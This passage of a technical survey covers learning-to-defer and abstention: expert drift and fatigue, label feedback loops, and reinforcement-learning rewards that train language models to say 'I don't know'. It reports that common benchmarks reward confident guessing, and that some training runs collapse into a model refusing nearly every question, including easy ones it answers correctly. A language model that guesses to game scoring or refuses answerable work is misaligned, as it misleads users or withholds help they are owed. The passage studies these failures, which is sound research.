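The solution is to add a second queue that holds one post and that reviewers serve first. A post goes there if the system can't yet tell whether its type is harmful on average. The number of posts that need this queue grows only with log T.

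With the second queue, the average loss per period exceeds that of an idealised benchmark by a term of order √(Kℓ), where K is the number of types and ℓ is the longest lifetime of a post, plus terms that vanish as T grows. The √(Kℓ) term remains because the benchmark reviews queued posts without delay, which no real system can do. A system that never uses reviewers, or sends them everything, can exceed the benchmark by order ℓ.

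### Other patterns of missing feedback

In some systems, labels arrive only when the model answers. A voice assistant that says it didn't understand gets no information about the right answer, whereas a wrong answer usually brings a complaint. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) studies this case. Here, underestimates of the model's accuracy can persist, because abstaining produces no labels that could correct them. For example, a model with an accuracy of 0.90 has a 5% chance of getting at least two of its first four answers wrong. If the learner relies on the observed average and abstains when it is below 0.75, it then abstains permanently. The learner should therefore be optimistic about the model's accuracy.

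The learner in Cortes and colleagues' paper chooses among K pairs, each with a classifier and an abstention rule. It can compute every pair's loss when it answers, but when it abstains, it can compute the loss only for pairs that would also have abstained. Suppose one pair abstains on half of the inputs, with a loss of 0.2 each time, and is wrong on 40% of the rest, for an average loss of 0.3. A learner that currently abstains on everything observes this pair's loss only when the pair also abstains, so it estimates the average at 0.2. Dividing each observed loss by the probability of observing it removes this bias. With this correction, the learner's regret is at most √(2(c² + 1)·T·log K), where c is the loss for abstaining.

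A system may also get feedback only on whether its own choice was right. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the learner either predicts a label or picks one of the experts available at the time, then observes whether that answer was correct. A wrong prediction doesn't reveal the true label. The learner therefore has to try every label and every available expert occasionally, with a total probability γ, and weight each observation by the inverse of the probability of the choice it made. A single set of scores covers the labels and the experts, so the classifier and the deferral rule are trained together.

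Dang and colleagues prove a regret of order T^(2/3), assuming among other things that the scores are linear in the input. A rough calculation explains the exponent. Trying options at random adds about γT to the regret, and the noise from the weights adds about √(T/γ). Both terms equal T^(2/3) when γ = T^(−1/3). For a million cases, γ is 0.01 and each term is about 10,000, before constants. Under a further condition on the scores, the regret improves to order √T.

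Even a learner that sees every true outcome can make a self-confirming error if querying an expert adds to its loss. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, study numerical prediction, where the learner can correct an expert's answer before using it. Suppose a weather model always forecasts three degrees too high, and its squared error would be 1 without that bias. Querying it adds 0.5 to the loss, and the learner's own prediction has a squared error of 2. With the full correction, querying gives a total loss of 1.5, below the learner's own 2. But while the learner has corrected only half of the bias, the total is 1.5² + 1 + 0.5 = 3.75. A learner that judges the expert by these early results stops querying it, and so never finishes learning the correction.

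The method of Montreuil and colleagues learns the correction and the deferral rule together. It calculates how much of an expert's past loss could be due to the correction being unfinished, and keeps requesting answers as long as the error after correction could still be low enough.

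## When the expert's answers serve as truth, or the expert changes

So far, each label has come from a source other than the expert, such as a later test. Many systems have no such source. A moderator's decision or a doctor's reading of a scan is often the only record of a case, and the operator stores it as the true label. The dataset looks complete, but it contains (x, m, m) in place of each triple (x, y, m).

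### What the learner sees

The effect follows directly from the definitions. Once m replaces y, the expert's recorded accuracy is 1 for every x. The classifier's recorded accuracy becomes a(x), the probability that its answer agrees with the expert's. With these values, the rule e(x) − f > q(x) tells the system to defer when

1 − f > a(x)

The system therefore keeps a case only if its probability of agreeing with the expert is at least 1 − f. This is Chow's rule with the fee as the reject cost and agreement in place of correctness.

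A consistent surrogate loss doesn't prevent this, because minimizing it leads to the best rule for whatever labels are used in training. With the Mozannar–Sontag loss and no fee, e = 1 for every input, so the optimal share for deferring, e/(1 + e), is always ½. The system then defers on every input where the expert's answer is at all uncertain.

On type C, the expert is right half the time. Suppose this holds whichever of the two labels is true. The expert then gives each label equally often, and no classifier can agree with more than 50% of the answers. With a fee of 0.05, keeping a case requires 95% agreement, so the system defers type C. The recorded loss is 0.05 per case, but the real loss is 0.55, and keeping the case would give 0.45.

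If the expert is also equally accurate on both labels in the other types, the results are:

| Type | Model accuracy q | Expert accuracy e | Highest possible agreement | Learned decision | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | defer | keep |
| B | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.67 | defer | defer |
| C | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | defer | keep |

The system defers every case and has an average loss of 0.205, compared with 0.1725 for a system with no expert and 0.130 for the best rule. More data of the same kind only makes the learner more likely to choose the wrong rule.

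The expert's unpredictable mistakes make the system defer more, but consistent mistakes make it defer less, because the classifier learns to copy them. Suppose the expert calls every scan of a certain kind healthy, although 60% of them show pneumonia. A classifier trained on these answers also learns to label them healthy. Since it always agrees with the expert, the system keeps these cases and is wrong on 60% of them, while its recorded error rate is zero.

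### Closed pipelines

*Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) studies systems in which the people who handle deferred cases also supply the training labels. In its example, a company wants to automate part of its hiring but has no suitable dataset. It asks some employees to judge the first applicants, trains a classifier on their decisions, and later defers difficult applicants to the same employees.

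The deferral rule in their model gives each expert a weight, counting the classifier as an expert. For each case, the system draws one or more experts according to these weights and takes the majority answer. There is no true label, so training treats this answer as correct, raising the weights of experts who agreed with it and lowering the rest.

Suppose ten experts judge applicants from two groups. Seven are always right about group 1 but right about only half of group 2, and the other three have the opposite bias. A system that picks one expert at random is right about 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85% of group 1 and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% of group 2. Keswani and colleagues prove that training doesn't narrow this gap on average.

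The chosen expert's answer becomes the label, so it always matches the label. Suppose each of ten experts starts with a weight of 0.10, and a training step adds 0.09 to the chosen expert's weight and subtracts 0.01 from each of the others. Each expert is chosen one time in ten, so its weight changes on average by 0.1 × 0.09 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0, whether the expert is usually right or usually wrong.

Individual runs do change, but by chance. An expert with more weight is chosen more often and so tends to gain still more. Because the updates don't depend on whether an expert is correct, all ten experts have the same chance of ending with the most weight. If one expert ends up deciding every case from group 2, there is a 70% chance that this expert is biased against the group.

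### Starting from prior knowledge

To remedy this, Keswani and colleagues propose setting the starting weights using prior knowledge of which experts suit which cases. A platform might favour moderators who write in the same dialect as a post, and a company employees who work in the applicant's field. In the example above, suppose the experts who are good with a group start with five times the weight of the others. The system is then right about 96% of group 1 and 84% of group 2, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12 before any training.

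Training then tends to increase the weight of experts who start ahead. But when the system consults one expert per case, this happens for the same reason as before, whether or not the expert is accurate, so training would also reinforce a mistaken prior.

One version of the method uses the prior knowledge only to set the starting weights, and the other blends it with the learned weights and gradually phases it out. In a simulated task with two clusters of points, one expert was always right on the first cluster and right 20% of the time on the second, and the other expert's accuracies were reversed. The first version reached 92% accuracy in one run with starting weights of only 0.6 to 0.4 in favour of the better expert for each cluster, compared with about 60% with equal weights. The blended version did not get above about 75%.

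The other test used about 25,000 Twitter posts in two dialects and 40 simulated moderators, 30 of whom were better at one dialect and 10 at the other. The system's prior knowledge covered only two suitable moderators for each dialect, and it took the majority answer of a panel of five. The two versions were 82% and 83% accurate, compared with 79% for random panels. On the dialect that the system handled worse, both reached 72%, compared with 66% for random panels and about 70% for training without prior knowledge. This last gain of about two points is small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of five points. Keswani and colleagues found no public dataset for running the test with real experts.

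### What audits and several experts can recover

An audit gets the truth about some cases from a source that doesn't share the expert's mistakes, such as a biopsy. Keswani and colleagues suggest labelling a small set of posts by hand and checking which moderators get them right. To decide whether to keep or defer type C cases, an operator has to detect a difference of 0.10 between the two options. If the model's and the expert's mistakes are independent, auditing about 200 of these cases reduces the standard error of that difference to about 0.05.

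An audit can also make the unaudited answers useful. Suppose it shows that the expert is right with probability e whichever of two labels is true, and the expert gives a certain label to a share s of the cases. The probability p that this label is correct is then

p = (s − (1 − e)) / (2e − 1)

For type A, s is 0.86 and e is 0.90, so p is 0.76/0.80 = 0.95, which is correct. For type B, the formula gives 0.70, also correct. For type C, the numerator and denominator are both 0, because answers that are right half the time carry no information about the label. The operator therefore needs true labels to train the classifier on type C, however many answers the expert has given.

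Comparing several experts' answers can expose unreliable ones without true labels. If two doctors are each right 90% of the time on a two-label problem and make mistakes independently, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. If both are guessing, they agree on 50%.

The majority answer may also be a better label than one person's. Suppose all ten experts in the hiring example judge each applicant from group 2, with ties settled by a coin toss. If the seven biased experts make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 86% of the time. Each of the three accurate experts agrees with it 86% of the time and each biased expert only 58%, so training favors the accurate experts. But if the seven share a prejudice and always give the same answer, they determine the majority. The accurate experts then agree with the label half the time and the biased ones always do, so training makes the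 system worse.

Keswani and colleagues prove a related result for smaller panels. Training can discover an accurate expert who was overlooked in the prior knowledge if accurate experts already hold more than half the weight for that group and the overlooked expert is drawn often enough.

### An expert whose accuracy changes

The consistency proofs also assume that the expert stays the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly called healthy, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A system that stores the expert's answers as truth can't detect such a change, because the expert's recorded accuracy is always 1.

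If e_t(x) is the expert's accuracy at time t and the task itself doesn't change, the best rule is to defer when

e_t(x) − f > q(x)

Time of day matters only if the expert's accuracy crosses the threshold for deferring. Suppose the expert is right on 92% of type B cases in the morning and 70% in the afternoon. With a fee of 0.05 and a model accuracy of 0.70, the system should defer these cases in the morning and keep them in the afternoon, for an average loss of 0.215. A rule that ignores the time uses the expert's average accuracy of 81% and always defers these cases, for a loss of 0.24. On type A cases, the model is more accurate than the expert even at the expert's usual 90%, so tracking fatigue doesn't reduce the loss.

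Mou and colleagues train two kinds of time-dependent deferral rule with the Mozannar–Sontag loss. One has a separate deferral output for each position in a sequence of cases. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier cases, including whether the expert was right. They show that the recurrent version is Bayes-consistent if the network is flexible enough. But training requires the true label and the expert's answer at every step.

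For CIFAR-10, the researchers simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of real annotators over a session of 200 images. They chose three of the 18 annotators, out of 2,571, whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points in the second half. The results therefore show what the method can do when an expert's accuracy changes unusually far. Accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7% for the annotator with the sharpest decline, and by 2.2 and 0.9 points for the other two. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last could be due to chance.

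On chest X-rays, the average AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.84 with a simulated radiologist who tired over the working week. Mou and colleagues took the timing of the changes from a study of radiology residents but exaggerated the swings so that accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, and they call the result a stress test. On hate speech, the recurrent version gained 0.9 to 1.4 points with three invented patterns of change.

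Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from learning the expert's usual schedule. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert had an unexpected bad spell, but still added no more than about 0.6 points. Relying on a learned schedule can also make results worse. When sequences ran ten steps longer than in training and one annotator's accuracy fell by ten points, the recurrent version did 1.6 points worse than a rule that ignores time.

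### Missing a recovery

A changing expert can also lead to a self-confirming error. If the expert performs badly for a while and the system almost stops deferring, it gets almost no new answers that could show when the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback.

This is the same remedy as random reviews for missing labels, but here the reviews can never stop, because the expert may change again. They also have to be frequent enough to detect a change before the expert changes back. A system that defers 2% of cases at random needs 500 cases on average to collect ten outcomes, which is usually too slow if the expert's good and bad spells last about 200 cases each.

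The online method of Dang and colleagues tries every option from time to time. Its regret bound allows the experts' accuracy to vary, but only if the whole sequence of changes is fixed before the learner makes its random choices. The bound covers a radiologist who is tired every afternoon, but not one who is tired because the system deferred too many scans.

### When deferring tires the expert

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation with a method called FALCON. In its model, the expert's accuracy depends on ρ, the number of cases handled so far in the session. Accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls towards a minimum along an S-shaped curve. ρ increases by 1 with each deferral and doesn't change when the system decides a case itself.

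Each decision now affects the loss on later cases, so comparing the two options case by case is no longer enough. Suppose the expert is right 95% of the time on the first deferred case of a session and 70% on the second, and each deferral adds a fee of 0.05 to the loss. The model's accuracy is 0.85 on the first case to arrive and 0.60 on the second. A case-by-case rule defers both, since the expert's accuracy minus the fee is higher than the model's accuracy each time (0.90 against 0.85, then 0.65 against 0.60). The total expected loss is 0.10 + 0.35 = 0.45. Deferring only the second case gives a loss of 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, because the expert is then 95% accurate on it.

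To find the best rule, let V(ρ) be the lowest expected loss on all the cases still to come if the expert has handled ρ cases. The system should defer the present case when

e(x, ρ) − f − ( V(ρ + 1) − V(ρ) ) > q(x)

The difference V(ρ + 1) − V(ρ) is how much deferring now adds to later losses. In the example it is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, five times the 0.05 that deferring the first case would save. It works like the queue-dependent fee of Saketos and colleagues, except that deferring makes the expert's future answers less accurate rather than delaying them. The difference can be negative during the warm-up, so the system may do well to defer an easy case just to give the expert practice.

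Zhang and colleagues limit the number of deferrals instead of penalizing each one. They keep the classifier fixed and train the deferral rule by reinforcement learning on simulated sessions with different fatigue curves. They measure accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage, the share of cases the system doesn't defer. On four image datasets, their method, FALCON, scored between 0.9 and 3.0 points higher than the best of four methods that assume the expert's performance is constant.

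The advantage grew with fatigue. On CIFAR-100, with every method trained separately for each fatigue curve, FALCON led by 0.8 points when the expert stayed accurate, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. Tracking the workload could alone explain part of this lead. To check, the researchers gave an ordinary deferral method a memory of the session but didn't train it to plan ahead. The memory helped when deferrals were rare and hurt when they were common, which is when planning should matter most.

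All the experts were simulated. One test used a fatigue curve from real mammogram readers, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, but the individual answers were artificial. The model assumes that every case is equally tiring and that the expert doesn't recover within a session. If the expert could recover during a few kept cases, ρ alone would not describe the expert's condition, and the rule would also have to account for how long ago the last deferrals were.

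### Loss of skill through disuse

An expert who gets too few cases may also become less accurate, over months instead of hours. Suppose a doctor is right on 92% of cases of some kind when seeing all of them, but would drop to 72% after no longer seeing any. The model is right on 80%, and the fee for deferring is 0.05. A system that defers these cases will continue to do so, with a loss of 0.13, because the doctor's accuracy minus the fee is 0.87, which is higher than the model's 0.80. If the system keeps the cases instead, the doctor's accuracy minus the fee falls to 0.67, so the system continues to keep them, with a loss of 0.20. Random deferrals wouldn't reveal that this second system could do better, because they would correctly measure the doctor's accuracy as 72%.

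Whether skills decline this much is uncertain. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the patient. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors found adenomas, which can develop into cancer, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics began using such software and in 22.4% afterward. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes this as a signal from a single before-and-after study. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned that factors other than AI might have influenced the findings.

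A later trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used the software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterwards, but the change from the start was not significant after adjusting for differences between patients.

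The trial could have missed a moderate decline. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, and some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. The two studies also measured different things. Budzyń and colleagues studied unassisted examinations by doctors who were still using the software for other patients, while Pedersen and colleagues studied those by doctors who had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary.

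In both studies, the doctors still examined every patient. A deferral system would handle some patients without them and leave them with a different mix of cases, so any loss of skill could be larger or smaller than in colonoscopy.

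## When deferral is a rewarded action

In the systems described so far, a deferral rule works alongside a classifier. A language model can do both jobs itself, because "I don't know" is one of the replies it can give. Reinforcement learning can train the model to choose between answering and abstaining. The model generates replies, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes replies with higher rewards more likely. A common scheme gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the error penalty.

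### The threshold behind the reward

If the model's answer to x is correct with probability q(x), answering earns on average

q(x) − λ·(1 − q(x)) = (1 + λ)·q(x) − λ

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better when

q(x) > λ / (1 + λ)

This is Chow's rule in different units. A wrong answer earns 1 + λ points less than a correct one, and abstaining earns 1 point less. The reject cost d is the second difference divided by the first, or 1/(1 + λ), so Chow's threshold of 1 − d equals λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 4, d is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8, as in the earlier example of Chow's rule.

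With λ = 0, a guess never does worse than abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score this way, with no credit for "I don't know", and they argue that such tests reward models for guessing. They propose stating a confidence target t in the prompt, along with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors, which is the λ whose threshold is t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a target of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula), and 9 points at 0.9. A single model can in principle be the best at every target if the target is stated; otherwise, a model that abstains more often does best at some penalties and one that answers more often does best at others.

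Instructions alone did little to make the models of 2025 abstain. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, that a wrong answer carried a penalty of 1 to 100 points. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that is right 90% of the time and wrong 10% of the time averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains averages 0.

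### From one threshold to a confidence score

A reward with a fixed λ measures only whether the model's accuracy on a question is above or below the threshold. With λ = 4, a model earns the maximum expected reward by abstaining on exactly the questions where its accuracy is below 0.8, even if it can't tell an accuracy of 0.10 from one of 0.75.

Using many thresholds reveals more. Let p be the threshold, and multiply all three rewards by 1 − p. A correct answer then earns 1 − p, a wrong one −p and abstaining 0, and the threshold stays at p. Suppose the model reports a confidence c and answers whenever c is at least p. Let z be 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. The reward is z − p for every threshold up to c and 0 for every threshold above it, so the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

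∫₀ᶜ (z − p) dp = c·z − c²/2 = ½·[ z − (c − z)² ]

The squared error (c − z)² is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast is. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) proves this identity.

If the answer is correct with probability q, the average reward is c·q − c²/2, which is highest at c = q. A score whose average is highest only for an honest report is called strictly proper. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time averages 0.245 by reporting 0.7, 0.225 by reporting 0.9 and 0.2 by reporting 1. Without the factor 1 − p, an honest report would still maximize the average reward, but the average would contain log(1 − c), and a single wrong answer reported with certainty would lose infinitely many points.

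### Results of training with a penalty

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) trained models with λ = 1 using GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. For each question, GRPO generates a group of replies, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that reply. If a group consists of one wrong answer and one "I don't know", a reward given only for correct answers scores both the same, so the model learns nothing from them. The three-valued reward scores "I don't know" higher, so training favours abstaining.

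On CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% with retrieved documents, and its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The version trained only for correctness answered 60.3% correctly but got 39.5% wrong, because it almost never abstained. Without retrieved documents, the reduction in errors came entirely from abstaining. Averaged over four benchmarks, wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% and correct answers from 32.1% to 31.0%.

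Mohamadi and colleagues call their version Reinforced Hesitation and train a separate model for each penalty. On logic puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie, a small Qwen model trained with λ = 1 got fewer than 2% wrong, compared with about 15% for λ = 0. The λ = 1 model abstained on around 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. The table below shows results for a larger Qwen model on difficult problems from MATH, a competition mathematics dataset. The last two columns show the average points per question at two penalties, calculated from the percentages.

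| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Points at λ = 1 | Points at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Each model is suited to the penalty it was trained with. The model for λ = 10 gives up a quarter of the correct answers to avoid a much smaller number of errors, which is worthwhile only when an error is very harmful.

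### How training can end in silence

The threshold λ/(1 + λ) describes the best policy, but training adjusts the model in small steps and may not reach that policy. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) shows how training can instead produce a model that answers almost nothing.

Their model first decides whether to answer. Let P be the probability that it answers and v the score that produces this probability, with P = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). On a question with accuracy q, answering earns m = (1 + λ)q − λ on average, so the expected reward is P·m. Training changes v, and P changes with v at the rate P(1 − P). The reward gradient, which is the push that training gives to v, is therefore

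P(1 − P) · m

The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. So a model that has nearly stopped answering learns very little from the reward, even on questions it would get right.

Engineers usually add a second force to prevent such drift. They penalise the model by β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities have moved from those of the base model, the model as it was before this training. If v₀ is the base model's score, this penalty pulls v back with a force of β·P(1 − P)·(v − v₀). The same factor appears again, and the total push is

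P(1 − P) · [ m − β·(v − v₀) ]

As P approaches 0, the gradients of the reward and the KL penalty both vanish. The penalty for never answering is also small. If the base model answers 88% of questions, a model that never answers has a KL divergence from it of −ln 0.12, or about 2.1. When β is 0.01, the penalty is only 0.02 points per question.

For a question with its own separate v, this does little harm. If β is small, the expression in brackets has the right sign except very close to the threshold, so P rises where answering earns points and falls where it loses them. The problem arises when questions share a score. Suppose λ is 4.5, so the threshold is 0.82, and the model is right on 25% of the hard questions and 95% of the easy ones. Answering earns −3.1 points on a hard question and 0.7 on an easy one. If 80% of questions are hard and the base model answers nearly everything, the average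 push on the shared score is proportional to 0.8 × (−3.1) + 0.2 × 0.7, or about −2.4. Training therefore lowers P for the easy questions along with the hard ones, and once P is tiny, so is the push that could separate the two groups.

Che and colleagues' collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average, which means that the average accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ).
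- The decisions on different questions depend on a shared internal signal with a limited range.
- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

In the class of models they analyse, removing any one of these prevents the collapse.

An operator could easily miss it. While P is small, v falls at a rate proportional to P, so P falls at a rate proportional to P² and is roughly proportional to 1/t after t steps. Since most answers lose points, the average reward rises towards 0 as they disappear, and the reward curve looks like that of an improving model.

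The model can recover because the few answers it still gives earn more reward on easy questions, and the shared signal comes to separate easy questions from hard ones. Recovery is very slow because the signal has a limited range. Che and colleagues show that measuring KL divergence from the base model to the trained one, instead of in the usual direction, would keep the answer rate from falling below a level proportional to β. The usual direction allows a rate of about 10⁻¹³ when β is 0.01.

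### When answers are rare, the penalty disappears

GRPO's normalisation causes a separate problem. Suppose each group has eight replies and the model answers so rarely that a group contains at most one answer. If that answer is correct, the rewards are 1 and seven zeros. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the answer's advantage is 2.65. If it is wrong and λ is 4.5, the mean is −0.56 and the standard deviation 1.49, so the advantage is −2.65. The penalty has cancelled out. For a group of G replies, the two advantages are always √(G − 1) and −√(G − 1), and the average push towards answering is

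P · (2q − 1) · √(G − 1)

This is positive whenever q is above ½. The model trains as if λ were 1, whatever penalty the designer chose. With λ = 4.5, it learns to answer more often on questions where its accuracy is between 0.50 and 0.82, although these answers lose points on average.

If most groups contain several answers, normalisation changes the size of the update but keeps its direction correct. On questions in this band, training therefore lowers the answer rate when it is high and raises it when it is very low. The rate settles near 1/G, so the group size G determines how often the model answers these questions.

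Some training methods discard groups in which every reply earns the same reward and generate replacements. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't prevent the collapse. Discarding these groups makes each training step more effective but requires more replies per step, and the expected push from the reward per generated reply stays exactly the same.

### Tests on real models

Che and colleagues first trained only a small decision component on signals from a frozen language model. In these runs, normalisation had the predicted effects, including removing the penalty when answers were rare.

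They then trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions, in three runs with different random seeds. The model got 80% of the questions right 15% to 35% of the time, and the other 20% right at least 90% of the time. The threshold was 0.82. Each reply had to begin with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly. These runs subtracted a baseline from the reward but did not divide by the standard deviation, so that normalisation cannot have caused what followed.

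On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the ability to answer correctly.

A control run shows that the pressure came from the reward signal on the hard questions. It used the same questions and random numbers but removed that signal, and the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three pairs of runs. At the end, the reward gradient on a fixed set of questions was 0 in the collapsed models and 108 in the control. The gradient pulling the collapsed models towards the base model was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

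The 7-billion-parameter model, trained only once, started out more cautious. When offered the chance to abstain, it answered about half of the questions it could answer. Its answer probability still collapsed by step 10 and stayed at about 0.0001 for some 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943 it recovered, and the median returned to 1.0, although the mean reached only 0.65. In the control run, the median rose to 0.93 within the first ten steps. None of the 1.5B runs recovered within 8,000 steps.

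The fast collapse and the clean control are strong evidence for the mechanism, but the researchers chose the mixture so that answering everything would lose points. They also gave the model a dedicated refusal token. Ordinary models refuse in free text, sometimes after a long chain of reasoning, and nobody has tested whether they collapse as fast.

### Collapse and success at λ = 1

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, had seen a similar collapse with free-text replies. They used GRPO with λ = 1 to train Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Abstention rose quickly while accuracy fell. With batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question, so all rewards in a group were equal and learning stopped.

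Their explanation is that early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and in such a group abstaining always has the positive advantage. Groups that also contain a correct answer could push the other way, but they are too rare. This fits the first condition of Che and colleagues, since the untrained model got 38.7% of the questions right and 55.3% wrong, so answering lost points at λ = 1.

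TruthRL used the same reward and method without collapsing. One reason Che and colleagues give is that at λ = 1 the threshold is already ½, so normalisation can't move it. Another is that the training questions may have been easy enough that answering all of them gained points, especially with retrieved documents. They add that average reward also rises during a collapse, so a rising average doesn't prove that training is healthy.

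The second reason is less convincing for the runs without retrieved documents. In those runs, the Llama model trained only for correctness answered every question and got 36.7% right on average, so answering everything on those benchmarks would lose points. The model trained with the three-valued reward still answered about half the questions. Perhaps the training questions were easier than the benchmarks, or the decision to abstain used more information than the limited signal in the analysis.

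The puzzle experiments of Mohamadi and colleagues fit the theory better. The model trained with λ = 0 solved 84% of puzzles correctly, which is above the thresholds for λ = 1 and 2 but below those for λ = 10 (0.91) and λ = 20 (0.95). With λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle. With λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. Mohamadi and colleagues take the recovery on easy puzzles as evidence that the model was learning its limits. The rise and fall also looks like a shorter version of the 7B model's collapse and recovery. Their training method does not divide by the standard deviation either.

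### One model for many targets

Training a new model for every penalty takes a lot of compute, and Kalai and colleagues propose a single model that follows whatever target the prompt states. Early attempts at this failed. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on MATH with penalties from 0 to 10 in the prompt, and its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 between separately trained models. Wu and colleagues made another attempt in 2025, but He and colleagues report that the hallucination rate hardly changed with the target.

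He and colleagues trace that failure to normalisation, which removes the penalty from more groups than the sparse ones that Che and colleagues analysed. If a group contains only two different rewards and a share ρ of the replies earned the higher one, the advantages are

√((1 − ρ)/ρ) for the higher reward and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)) for the lower

The rewards themselves don't appear in the signal, so a group with only correct and wrong answers gives the same signal at a target of 0.1 as at 0.9. The same is true of a group with only wrong answers and abstentions. Only groups with all three outcomes carry information about the size of the penalty, and these were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group size from 8 to 16 didn't solve the problem.

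The paper's method, RLEC, drops the division by the standard deviation. The size of the penalty p/(1 − p) then affects training, but it grows without limit as p approaches 1, so questions with high targets can dominate. RLEC therefore multiplies all rewards by (1 − p)ᵇ, which leaves the threshold at p. At p = 0.9, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −9 when b is 0, compared with 0.1 and −0.9 when b is 1. Training starts at b = 0, where the model learns to distinguish targets, and moves gradually to b = 1, where updates are more stable. With b fixed at 1, the model did not learn to distinguish targets.

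Raising the accuracy target in the prompt from 10% to 90% increased a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. The largest shortfalls were on tests of obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, even the 30-billion-parameter version was 37 percentage points below the target on average.

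RLEC doesn't remove the factor P(1 − P), so its success doesn't rule out a collapse on harder material. Much of its training uses low targets, which reward answering and so work against the first condition. On the same benchmarks, a model trained only for correctness, which rarely abstains, had a positive average score across all the targets.

### Changing the normalisation or the reward

Dropping the division by the standard deviation restores the intended penalty, and in He and colleagues' comparison it made no consistent difference to ordinary accuracy. It can't prevent the collapse by itself, because the 1.5B runs collapsed even without the division.

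KARL changes the reward instead. If at least one reply in the group is correct, correct answers earn +1 and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and errors earn −1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use a simpler reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 otherwise, so groups with only errors and abstentions don't push the model toward either. The second stage uses the adaptive reward for every question.

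The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions, with points per 100 questions calculated from the percentages.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Points at λ = 1 | Points at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Correctness only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
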